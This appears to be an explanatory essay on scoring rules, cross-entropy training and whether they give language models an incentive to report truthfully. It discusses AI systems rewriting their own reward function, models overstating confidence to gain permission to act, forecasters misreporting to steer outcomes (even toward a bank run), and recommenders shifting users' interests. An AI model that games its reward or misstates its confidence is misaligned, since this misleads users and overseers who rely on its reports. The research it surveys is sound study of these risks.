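The prediction that matches the text has the lowest possible expected loss, about 3.2 nats less than the truthful prediction each time the phrase appears. Strict propriety makes 80% the unique best answer, so every other strictly proper score has the same optimum. That optimum would be the same even if the network contained a perfect detector of falsehoods.

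Distinguishing the true answer from the popular one could still help a network predict text. Suppose the true answer, "movement", follows a phrase 95% of the time in veterinary textbooks and 10% of the time in travel blogs. A network that can tell the two answers apart and recognise the kind of text can predict both kinds well. Training on cross-entropy can therefore favour a network that represents the truth without favouring one that states it in every context.

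TruthfulQA, published in 2021, tests models on questions that people often answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The largest models of that time tended to be the least truthful, as one would expect if they had learned more of what people write, including these misconceptions. Those models are now very old. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence up to 2025 that language models can replicate errors in their training data, but also evidence that later stages of training reduce common misconceptions and belief in conspiracy theories.

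Some of that later training still uses cross-entropy. In instruction tuning, if the people who wrote the example responses say that bulls charge at movement, predicting "movement" gives the lowest loss. The formula is the same as before, so the improvement comes from the text. If the responses contained the error, predicting the error would give the lowest loss.

### Confident errors from accurate text

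Kalai and colleagues prove that even if the training text contains no falsehoods, a model that fits it well will still write falsehoods if some facts follow no pattern it could learn. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already proved a version of this result that did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers.

The newer proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose there are V true statements and E false ones, and the training text contains only true ones. The proof uses a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are false statements chosen uniformly at random. The language model is used to classify a statement as true if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E. Let δ be the difference between the share of the training text above this threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

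1. A false item is misclassified if the model gives it more than 1/E. Each false statement comes up with probability 1/E, so the chance of this mistake is the number of such statements divided by E. That is no more than the total probability the model gives them.
2. A true item is misclassified if the model gives it 1/E or less. The chance that the training text produces such a statement is at most δ higher than the chance that the model produces a statement at or below the threshold.
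3. The model's statements at or below the threshold include some that are true. There are at most V of these, with a probability of at most 1/E each, so they add up to no more than V/E. The rest are false.
4. Add the two chances of a mistake. Since each kind of item makes up half the test, their sum is twice the misclassification rate. It is at most the probability that the model writes something false, plus V/E, plus δ.

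Rearranging gives

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

A person whom the training text never mentions has one true birthday and 364 false ones. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as false and gets half the test wrong. For this model δ is zero, and the inequality implies that at least 99.7% of the dates it writes will be wrong. The actual figure is 364 out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

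A model with a large δ could escape the bound, but training with cross-entropy tends to keep δ small. Suppose we multiply all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities so they sum to one. Kalai and colleagues show that the expected loss changes at a rate of exactly δ as the factor moves away from 1. If δ isn't close to zero, this simple adjustment would lower the loss, so a flexible enough network will probably learn it during training.

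The expected number of errors depends on how many facts are rare. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. This estimate uses Alan Turing's finding that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. I. J. Good published the finding in 1953, a year after he proposed the logarithmic score.

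A program that looks up answers in a reliable database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never write a false birthday, but it would have a very high log loss as a predictor of human text. People who write "Her birthday is" usually know the date, so the best prediction of their next words is a date, even for a model that doesn't know which one. The model therefore learns the confident phrasing along with the facts, and also uses it when it lacks the facts.

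### Three meanings of "incentive"

The last premise is that the model acts to improve its score. The claim that cross-entropy gives a model an incentive could mean any of three things, and the mathematics supports some of them much more strongly than others.

People who say that a model trained with cross-entropy has an incentive to be honest may mean a fact about the objective: expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the text. This follows from Gibbs' inequality and holds whether or not anyone trains a network.

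"Incentive" may also mean a pressure that training exerts on the parameters. With a softmax, the slope of the expected log loss with respect to a token's logit (its raw score before the softmax) is p − q, the predicted probability minus the true frequency. For the overconfident model of tea, coffee and milk, the slopes are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it lowers the logit for "tea" and raises the other two. The pressure stops when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies, because all the slopes are then zero.

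Under the proportional charge, the slope is p(Σ q(z)p(z) − q), where the sum runs over all the words z. Even if the model starts with the exact frequencies, the slopes are −0.06 for "tea", 0.024 for "coffee" and 0.036 for "milk", so training pushes "tea" up and the others down. Whether a score is proper therefore affects training, although the calculation doesn't involve beliefs or wishes. But real networks share their parameters across contexts, so the updates from one phrase may conflict with those from another.

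Finally, they may mean that the network has an aim, and selects its outputs because it expects them to lower its loss. The algebra doesn't support this. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten, an estimate of 0.7 for the probability of heads also minimises log loss on those tosses, even though the estimate has no aim.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical definition of an incentive, based on a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One point in the diagram is a decision and another is the quantity it should maximise. A variable has a "response incentive" if every optimal way of making the decision would respond to some change in that variable. The paper's example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects the grade, so every optimal predictor that knows the school would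 give some applicants a different prediction if their race were changed. Gender has no effect on grades in the example, so an optimal predictor can ignore it. Removing the school from the predictor's data removes the response incentive on race.

This definition describes what all the best predictors have in common, not what any predictor wants. Under it, whether predicting text involves an incentive to respond to the truth depends on whether there is a path of arrows from the truth, through the training text, to the prediction. Veterinary textbooks provide such a path. If bulls really did charge at red, the textbooks would say so, and a good predictor of the textbooks would change its predictions to match. But travel bloggers who repeat the popular story would write the same thing either way. No arrow leads from the truth to their text, so an optimal predictor of their blogs has no incentive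 to respond to it.

Everitt and colleagues also define an "instrumental control incentive", which requires a path from the decision through some variable to the quantity being maximised. A system that recommends posts can have such an incentive over its users' opinions if changing them would produce more clicks. Under teacher forcing the text is fixed, so there is no path from a prediction to the next token. The diagrams show only which incentives are possible and, as Everitt and colleagues note, can't show how strong they are.

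They also contrast their work with mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for self-interested participants, which includes how to pay forecasters. The main difficulty there is that participants have private information or preferences. AI designers are in a different position because training can alter the system itself. A farmer paying a forecaster has to accept the forecaster's beliefs and can choose only the payment, while gradient descent changes whatever produces the prediction.

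### Whether training creates an aim

Training might produce a network with an aim even though the algebra doesn't require it. The best-known argument about this concerns reinforcement learning, in which training rewards actions instead of scoring predictions. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward changes a system without necessarily becoming what the system wants. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up, but it need not make the robot want the button to be pressed.

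One objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that went along with reward, including putting rubbish in bins. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it didn't produce people whose main aim is to pass on their genes. Turner says a loss works similarly, by reshaping the network.

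Other researchers thought Turner was too confident in the essay. Some replied that a system that understands its situation well will get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by merely trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the reward-seeking system wherever the two behave differently. Others thought the point was familiar, and that the confusion came from using "target" both for what a training algorithm improves and for what the trained system pursues. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's claims to one family of reinforcement learning algorithms.

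In a later review, Turner withdrew the original argument that a system early in training would have no concept of reward, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from ordinary reinforcement learning. As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a version of Claude had opportunities to rewrite its own reward function and did so in well under 1% of trials. This is evidence against one kind of reward-seeking, but a model could still choose ordinary actions because they earn reward, and Turner says nobody knows how to test for that reliably.

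The case that training makes a model want a good score is weaker for cross-entropy than for reinforcement learning. The argument that reward-seekers would do better assumes there is some way to get reward without completing the task. Under teacher forcing, a network can lower its loss only by giving more probability to the tokens that occur. A network that wanted a low loss could give the same outputs as one that simply predicted text, in which case the loss would not favor either. The pressure to lower the loss also ends when training does. *Two Notions of a Goal*, a LessWrong essay, distinguishes feedback that shapes an agent from the agent's own choice of actions, and points out that only the second continues after a training cut-off.

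The argument for honesty would fail even if its last premise were true. A network whose only goal was a low log loss on the text about bulls would give "colour" a probability of 80%, whether or not it had learned that bulls charge at movement.

### Grading answers as right or wrong

Cross-entropy scores a model's prediction of each token, whereas later training and testing usually grade a whole response as an answer. The usual grading gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used language model tests graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

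They argue that this keeps models guessing after pretraining, because developers improve their models on these tests. Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. With a target of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. An answer with a 70% chance of being right is worth −2 points on average, so abstaining is better.

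With a single target t, a model only has a reason to reveal whether its confidence is above or below t. Asking the same question with every target between 0 and 1 would reveal the confidence itself. If a correct answer earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t, which is the same scheme on a different scale, the total over all targets is a quadratic score, as it was for the traveller's thresholds. Kalai and colleagues want the target written into the question because the best policy depends on it. If graders don't say how many points they deduct for a wrong answer, no model can be best for every possible deduction unless it is always right.

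### Rewarding a stated confidence

A model can also write down how confident it is. This number is much closer to a forecaster's report than the softmax output is, because it says something about the answer and can be false. Turtel and colleagues rewarded a model's stated probabilities for news events. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a similar method for questions with known answers. The model writes an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and training rewards it with

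R = a − (c − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. They call the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when c = p, so the best confidence for any answer is its true probability of being right. The remaining term, p², rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 50% chance of being right is worth 0.25, and one with a 90% chance is worth 0.81.

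Replacing the quadratic score with the logarithmic score breaks this. With the best confidence, the expected reward becomes

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, has an expected reward of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0, which beats any honest attempt whose chance of being right is above zero and below about 65%. Giving more weight to correctness shrinks that range but never removes it, because the expected penalty for uncertainty rises infinitely steeply as the chance of being right increases from zero. Damani and colleagues therefore require a score with a limit on its penalties. The logarithmic score is still strictly proper for the confidence, but unlike a weather forecaster, the model can affect the outcome it is predicting by choosing its answer.

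The RLCR researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To make some questions uncertain, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They compared RLCR with the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and also tested both trained models on six other sets of questions.

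| | Correct answers | Squared error of confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| HotPotQA, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotPotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Other tests, before this training | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Other tests, right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other tests, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

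The first row weakens the argument that cross-entropy teaches honesty, because it shows a base model whose stated confidences were far from its actual success rate. Pretraining can calibrate a model's token probabilities without calibrating the confidence it states in writing, since a written "90%" is just more text to predict.

The right-or-wrong reward left the model overconfident. Its calibration error of 0.37 equals its share of wrong answers, as it would if its stated confidence were always 100%. RLCR almost removed the calibration error on HotPotQA with little loss of accuracy. Most of its improvement in squared error can be explained by average confidence matching overall accuracy. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always gave 62.1% as its confidence would have a squared error of 0.24, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. RLCR's confidences also carried some information about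 individual answers. A correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the right-or-wrong reward.

Damani and colleagues checked whether the improvement came from the reward or from asking the model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When they asked the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward for such a discussion, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they left out the discussion after RLCR training, the error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. On mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same share of correct answers, but a separate network trained to judge the answers did equally well.

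Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar questions, with an error of 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers to the same question when only one could be right, which a person reporting coherent beliefs wouldn't do.

RLCR gives a model an incentive to be honest in the sense that the reward is highest when the model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. Training measurably pushes the model in that direction. If a model had an internal belief of 90% about answers that were right 60% of the time, training would push its stated confidence towards 60%. That is good for users, who care how often the answers are right, but it means that calibrated confidence doesn't prove that the model reported what it believed.

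### Answers nobody can check, and rewards for sounding sure

RLCR requires known correct answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen adapt peer prediction for cases where these are unknown, rewarding answers according to how well different models' answers help to predict each other. They report that training with this reward restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious fine-tuning, even when the model calculating the reward had only 0.135 billion parameters. The reward still depends on other models' answers, so it does not measure agreement with the facts.

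A proper score also stops rewarding honesty if the stated confidence brings some other benefit. Suppose a coding assistant may make a change without asking if it states a confidence of at least 90%, and earns extra reward when it does. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation. If the assistant has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% raises the expected squared error by 0.2², or 0.04. Exaggerating therefore increases its expected total reward if the extra reward is more than 0.04 in the same units. If it has a 30% chance of being right, stating 90% raises the expected squared error by 0.36, so the extra reward would have to be more than 0.36.

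A gradual rule has the same problem. Suppose the chance of permission equals the stated confidence, permission is worth w, and the weight on the quadratic score is 1. The best report is the true probability plus w/2, up to a maximum of 100%. If permission is worth 0.2, an assistant with a 70% chance of being right does best by stating 80%. The incentive is the same as in the flood barrier example, with permission to act in place of the engineer's contract.

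Lovén and colleagues prove that the combined payoff shifts the best report away from the true probability, whether or not the system reasons about its reward. They also tested this prediction in 540 configurations of an experiment with language models and found the expected exaggeration. The experiment generated several responses and selected the one with the highest payoff, so it shows which reports the payoff favours, but not that a model had learned to exaggerate on its own.

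## When predictions influence what they are scored on

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who wants only a good score can still gain by misreporting if the forecast is a performative prediction, one that changes the probability of the event it is about. The proof that honest reporting is optimal compares possible reports while holding the distribution of outcomes, q, fixed. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event.

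Consider an analyst whom lenders follow closely. When the analyst reports a probability p that a firm will go bankrupt, some lenders react, and the probability becomes

q(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p

The only accurate report is 25%, since 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. Its expected log loss is 0.562. A report of 4.7% reassures the lenders, which lowers the chance of bankruptcy to 12.8% and the expected log loss to 0.434, the lowest the analyst can get. The table splits each expected loss into entropy and divergence.

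| Report | Probability that follows | Entropy | Divergence | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.6% | 0.338 | 0.159 | 0.497 |
| 4.7% | 12.8% | 0.383 | 0.051 | 0.434 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.693 |

When q is fixed, a forecaster can change only the divergence, which is zero if the report is honest. This analyst's report also changes q, and so the entropy. Reporting 4.7% instead of 25% lowers the chance of bankruptcy from 25% to 13%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. This adds 0.051 to the divergence but subtracts 0.179 from the entropy.

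The quadratic score does worse here. Its expected value is 0.2 + 0.8p − 0.4p², which rises from p = 0 to p = 1, so the best report is 0%, even though the firm would still have a 10% chance of failing. The logarithmic score rules out that report because its expected penalty would be infinite.

### How far the best report is from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study this problem for any strictly proper score. With two outcomes, their main formula follows from the concave curve H and the line that touches it at p. The event now has probability q(p), so the expected charge for reporting p is the height of that line at q(p):

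H(p) + H′(p)[q(p) − p]

At the best report (unless it is exactly 0% or 100%), the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

q(p) − p = −q′(p) H′(p) / H″(p)

Here q′(p) is the forecaster's influence, the rate at which the event's probability rises with the report, and H″(p) measures how sharply the curve bends. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same condition for any number of outcomes. For the logarithmic score it becomes

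q(p) − p = q′(p) × p(1 − p) log[(1 − p)/p]

For the analyst's best report, the right side is about 0.081, which is the gap between 4.7% and 12.8%.

The right side is zero only if the report has no influence at that point or if p is 50%. An accurate report is therefore the best one only by coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues draw the function q(p) at random from a broad class of smooth functions and show that, for any smooth strictly proper score, the probability that the best report is accurate is zero, leaving aside reports that rule out an outcome completely.

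The formula also shows whether the best report is too high or too low. When the best report is below 50%, it is too low if reports encourage the event and too high if they discourage it, as a warning about traffic might. In both cases, the misreport pushes the event's probability further from 50%, which makes the event easier to predict.

Under the quadratic score, the error is at most half the forecaster's influence. Under the logarithmic score, it is at most 0.224 times the influence, because p(1 − p) log[(1 − p)/p] never exceeds 0.224. For example, if a ten-point rise in the report raises the event's probability by one point, the influence is 0.1, and the largest possible error is 5 percentage points with the quadratic score and just over 2 with the logarithmic. A forecaster with little influence therefore gains little by misreporting.

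Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes and the quadratic score. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared differences between the reported and true probabilities. The average error was 0.10, about the same as stating one probability 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low. The simulated forecasts strongly influenced the outcomes, because each case assigned a separate random distribution of outcomes to each confident report. Most real forecasts presumably have much less influence.

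### Several accurate reports

Accuracy may not be enough. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

q(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. The expected log loss is 0.325 for both 10% and 90%, and the score gives no reason to prefer the report that spares the bank. If inaccurate reports are allowed too, the best is about 97%. It makes a run 94% likely and has an expected loss of 0.252. The best low report, 5.5%, has an expected loss of 0.301. A system that chose its reports to minimise log loss would therefore help to cause the run.

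### Scores that reduce the error

With two outcomes, a client can make the error as small as they like by choosing a curve whose slope is small compared with its second derivative. For the curve H(p) = −e^(Kp)/K, H′(p)/H″(p) is 1/K everywhere, so the error is the forecaster's influence divided by K. With K = 60, the analyst's best report is 27.5%, and the firm then has a 26.5% chance of failing.

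However, the penalty for misreporting varies enormously with the true probability. With K = 60, misreporting by a given amount lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A client who pays cents for accuracy near 50% would have to pay hundreds of dollars for it near 67%. An AI system trained with this score might learn little about events with a probability near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with a comparable guarantee has this imbalance, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

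A forecaster paid this way still prefers some accurate reports to others. Because the curve falls as p rises, the forecaster in the bank example would choose a report close to 90%. Replacing p with 1 − p in the formula would lead the forecaster to choose a report close to 10%, so the client has to know which outcome is preferable.

With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. When forecasts have little influence, the smallest error any score can guarantee is at least proportional to that influence. These are worst-case results. A client who knew how reports affected the event could do better, but could also work out the accurate report without asking.

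### Forecasts for each possible decision

Sometimes no report is accurate. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always keeps cases low. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many. This can happen only if q(p) jumps, as it does here at the policymakers' threshold.

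The forecaster can avoid the problem by giving a separate forecast for each decision: a 0% chance of many cases with distancing, and a 100% chance without. Both are accurate whatever the policymakers do. This works because the forecast affects cases only through the decision. If it also frightened people into staying at home, the probability for each decision would again depend on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that someone who knows only which variables affect which can be sure that accurate conditional forecasts exist if and only if the conditioning variables block every path from the forecast to the outcome.

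Scoring these forecasts adds a difficulty because the client sees the outcome of only one decision. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) in which a company starts whichever of two projects has the higher forecast. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the company starts A, and the expected log loss is 0.693. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the company starts B, and the expected loss is only 0.562. The misreport halves the company's chance of success, but no one can detect it from the forecaster's record, because the forecast for B is accurate and the forecast for A is never tested.

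Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric score, which treats success and failure alike, gives good incentives when the client picks the option with the highest forecast. They also constructed an asymmetric score that does. A simple score of this kind gives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the chosen project succeeds and 1 + p² if it fails. An honest forecaster then expects a penalty of 1 − p², which falls as the chance of success rises. The expected penalty is 0.75 for project A and 0.94 for project B, so the forecaster wants the company to start A and has no reason to hide that A is better.

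They also found that in decision markets, where many traders update a shared forecast before the client decides, a trader can always gain by exaggerating.

### The general impossibility and its remedies

The asymmetric score works because the client follows a known rule. Boeken and colleagues show that no ordinary scoring rule works for every way the forecast can affect the decision, except trivial rules such as a constant score.

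Their proof constructs a client whose choices give an honest forecaster a worse expected score than a dishonest one. Suppose an event has a 50% chance under decision A and a 10% chance under decision B, and the client chooses B only if the forecast for B is exactly 12%. An honest forecaster reports 10% for B, so the client chooses A and the expected log loss is 0.693. A forecaster who reports 12% gets the client to choose B and has an expected loss of 0.327. The 12% forecast is wrong even though the client chooses B and can therefore test it. A similar construction works if the client chooses partly at random.

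No real client behaves quite like this. The theorem rules out a score that works for every possible client, so anyone relying on a proper score has to know something about how people will react to the forecast.

One remedy requires the client to choose the decision with the highest expected benefit according to the forecast. The client then pays the forecaster the resulting benefit, plus a small bonus from a strictly proper score. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two decisions. If project A is worth 0.50 on average and project B 0.25, a bonus between 0 and 0.2 gives the forecaster no reason to mislead the client into choosing B, but still rewards an accurate forecast for A. The logarithmic score would need a cap to stay within such a range. The forecaster can still report any probability below 50% for B, because B will not be chosen and nobody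 will find out whether the forecast was right.

The other remedy is to charge for the divergence alone, so that making the outcome more predictable earns nothing. Suppose the analyst publishes the same forecast p for n similar firms and a share s of them fail. The client charges

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The second term removes the part of the squared difference that comes from chance. The expected charge is exactly [q(p) − p]², which is 0.0066 for a report of 4.7% and zero for a report of 25%. This holds for as few as two firms, although a single charge may then be far from its expected value, or even negative. Boeken and colleagues give one such formula for the quadratic score and another for a score for continuous outcomes.

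The method requires repeated outcomes after the same forecast, so it can't be used for a national election. It also removes the incentive to gather information. Under an ordinary proper score, the hay farmer's forecaster gained by looking at the radar because better information lowered the entropy. If the client penalizes only divergence, a forecaster who gives every firm the average failure rate has an expected penalty of zero, the same as one who has studied each firm's accounts.

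Boeken and colleagues discuss two other approaches. In the first, the client chooses partly at random and divides each score by the probability of the decision taken. If the client picks the less promising project 5% of the time and multiplies its score by 20, both forecasts count equally on average, whichever project the forecaster favours. However, the client then makes a worse decision one time in twenty. In the second, proposed by Rubi Hudson, several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. If each of two forecasters is scored by their own loss minus the other's, a more predictable outcome helps both equally, so neither gains by bringing it about.

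### Two ways to train on the same outcomes

The results so far describe a forecaster who works out the effect of each possible report and chooses the best report. A network trained on the outcomes of its own forecasts may behave differently, depending on how the training program uses the loss.

Gradient descent treats each outcome as fixed. After the firm fails or survives, the program calculates how a slightly different p would have changed the loss on that outcome, but not how it would have changed the outcome itself. With a softmax output, the average slope with respect to the logit is therefore p − q(p). At a report of 4.7%, this is 0.047 − 0.128, or −0.081, so training raises the report. The report stops rising at 25%, where the slope is zero. Each step lowers the loss on the outcomes that have just occurred, yet the average loss rises from 0.434 to 0.562 because higher reports make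 bankruptcy more common.

Reinforcement learning can lead to the opposite result. The program samples different reports, observes the loss that follows each one and makes those with lower losses more likely. Reports near 5% are followed by lower losses than reports near 25%, so training favours them. The two cases differ only in the training method, not in the scoring rule.

Oesterheld and colleagues draw this distinction in an appendix. They recommend methods that treat outcomes as fixed, because these settle on accurate reports without choosing among them to lower the loss. In the bank example, gradient descent with small steps would end at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. What happened to the bank would still depend on the starting point, but nothing in the training would favour a run.

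Their argument is theoretical. They note that learning may fail to converge, and that a network trained this way might pursue some other objective on new questions. Reinforcement learning also does not always create the problem. Turtel and colleagues used it to train their forecasting model on questions about past news, so the forecasts could not change the answers.

### What fixed text guarantees

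Under teacher forcing, no prediction can change the text, so the influence q′(p) is zero. The formula for the error then gives q(p) = p, so the accurate prediction again has the lowest expected loss. This holds for any strictly proper score, whatever the network computes internally.

Under teacher forcing, a network cannot lower its training loss by steering the text towards something predictable. When it generates text after training, it could make that text more predictable, for example by repeating itself, but training never rewarded it for doing so. Cao and colleagues instead measured a drift towards less predictable text in base models, but this is weak evidence about the models' aims, since an accumulation of small errors explains it well enough.

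The guarantee covers the words in the text but not the network's intermediate results. Most language models are transformers, which compute lists of numbers at each position in the text and can use them in calculations at later positions. When the network predicts the tenth word badly, gradient descent therefore also adjusts the calculations it made at the third. A network might learn to compute something at one position that helps predict a later word but not the next one.

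Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested whether language models prepare for later words, which they call "pre-caching". Their alternative explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that whatever helps with the next word happens to help with later words too. To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" networks, in which the loss at one position could not adjust the calculations at earlier ones. A myopic network can still use its earlier results, but training does not shape those results for later use.

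The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparing for later positions was useful. At each position, the network received a random number x and a switch. The right answer was x if the switch was off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions if it was on. When the switch was on 30% of the time, a small transformer with ordinary training had a scaled error of 0.003, while the myopic version had 1.03. Always answering zero would have given 1.26. The ordinary network calculated sin(10x) as soon as it received x, although the answer at that position never required it.

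Preparation mattered much less for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens.

| Network | Log loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Unable to read earlier positions | 5.33 |

Reading earlier positions lowered the ordinary network's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic network kept about 94% of that benefit. So most of the information that later predictions used from earlier positions was present even without training the network to store it for them.

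They also estimated how much preparing for later predictions worsens the current one. They trained another network that used the ordinary network's results for earlier positions but had only the next token to predict. Its loss was 3.26, about 0.02 nats per token lower than the ordinary network's.

The gap between ordinary and myopic training also grew with model size in a second set of models, Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues started these runs from networks that had already been trained the ordinary way, so the gap may partly measure how hard it is to unlearn preparation. The largest of these models is small by current standards. The trend suggests that the effect is larger in today's models, but doesn't show by how much.

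The score remains proper despite this kind of preparation, because the text does not change and a network flexible enough to predict every position perfectly would still have the lowest total loss. A network with limited capacity has to divide it between positions, so its prediction at one of them may be slightly worse than it could have been.

### When a model's output becomes training data

The training text is fixed during a run, but a deployed model can change the text that developers collect for the next one. Suppose people write "tea", "coffee" and "milk" 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a model learns these frequencies exactly. Its users generate text at a temperature of 0.5, which raises the share of "tea" to 66%. If the model's output makes up 40% of the next training text, "tea" appears 56% of the time, and the next model learns that figure. If developers repeat the cycle, the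 share settles at about 64%.

Every model in this series predicts its own training text perfectly, and no model improves its own score by making "tea" more common. The drift comes from the temperature setting and the reuse of output as training text. Gradient descent on each new collection of text still treats the words as fixed, as it did the analyst's outcomes.

The situation changes if models are compared by their losses on data they have influenced. For example, ten copies of the analyst's model might each advise the lenders of a different town. Gradient descent keeps their reports near 25%, with some scatter. The expected loss is 0.528 for a copy that reports 20% and 0.594 for one that reports 30%. If the developers regularly replace the worst copies with duplicates of the best, they select for low reports, even though each copy's training pushes it back towards 25%.

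Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found this effect in simulations. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the training method would teach that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the system behaves that way. An incentive to change the data can be present but not revealed until someone changes the training method.

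Their simplest test had two random quantities, both zero on average, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed all the variation in the other at the next step, which slightly raised the current loss and lowered the next one. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often predicted more than 0.5.

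A longer time horizon explains some of these failures, because selection can reward a prediction for its effect on later losses, but others occurred when selection was based on only one step. Krueger and colleagues propose correlation as another cause, and tested it with a game in which cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, and set it to count only the immediate reward. In three of five runs, the system still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. A system that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so it tends to receive the point from its earlier cooperation now, and Q-learning wrongly credits that point to the current action.

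They also simulated a news recommender, a one-layer network that predicted which kind of article each user would click. By design, users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them, and those who disliked its choices visited less often. Adding population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%.

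Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefit of changing one copy went to a different learner. This reduced failures in their simple tests almost to the level of ordinary training, but it did not work well for the recommender. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users, so it cannot be used to estimate how much real recommenders change them. It does show that engineers can make a system start exploiting its influence without changing the loss function.
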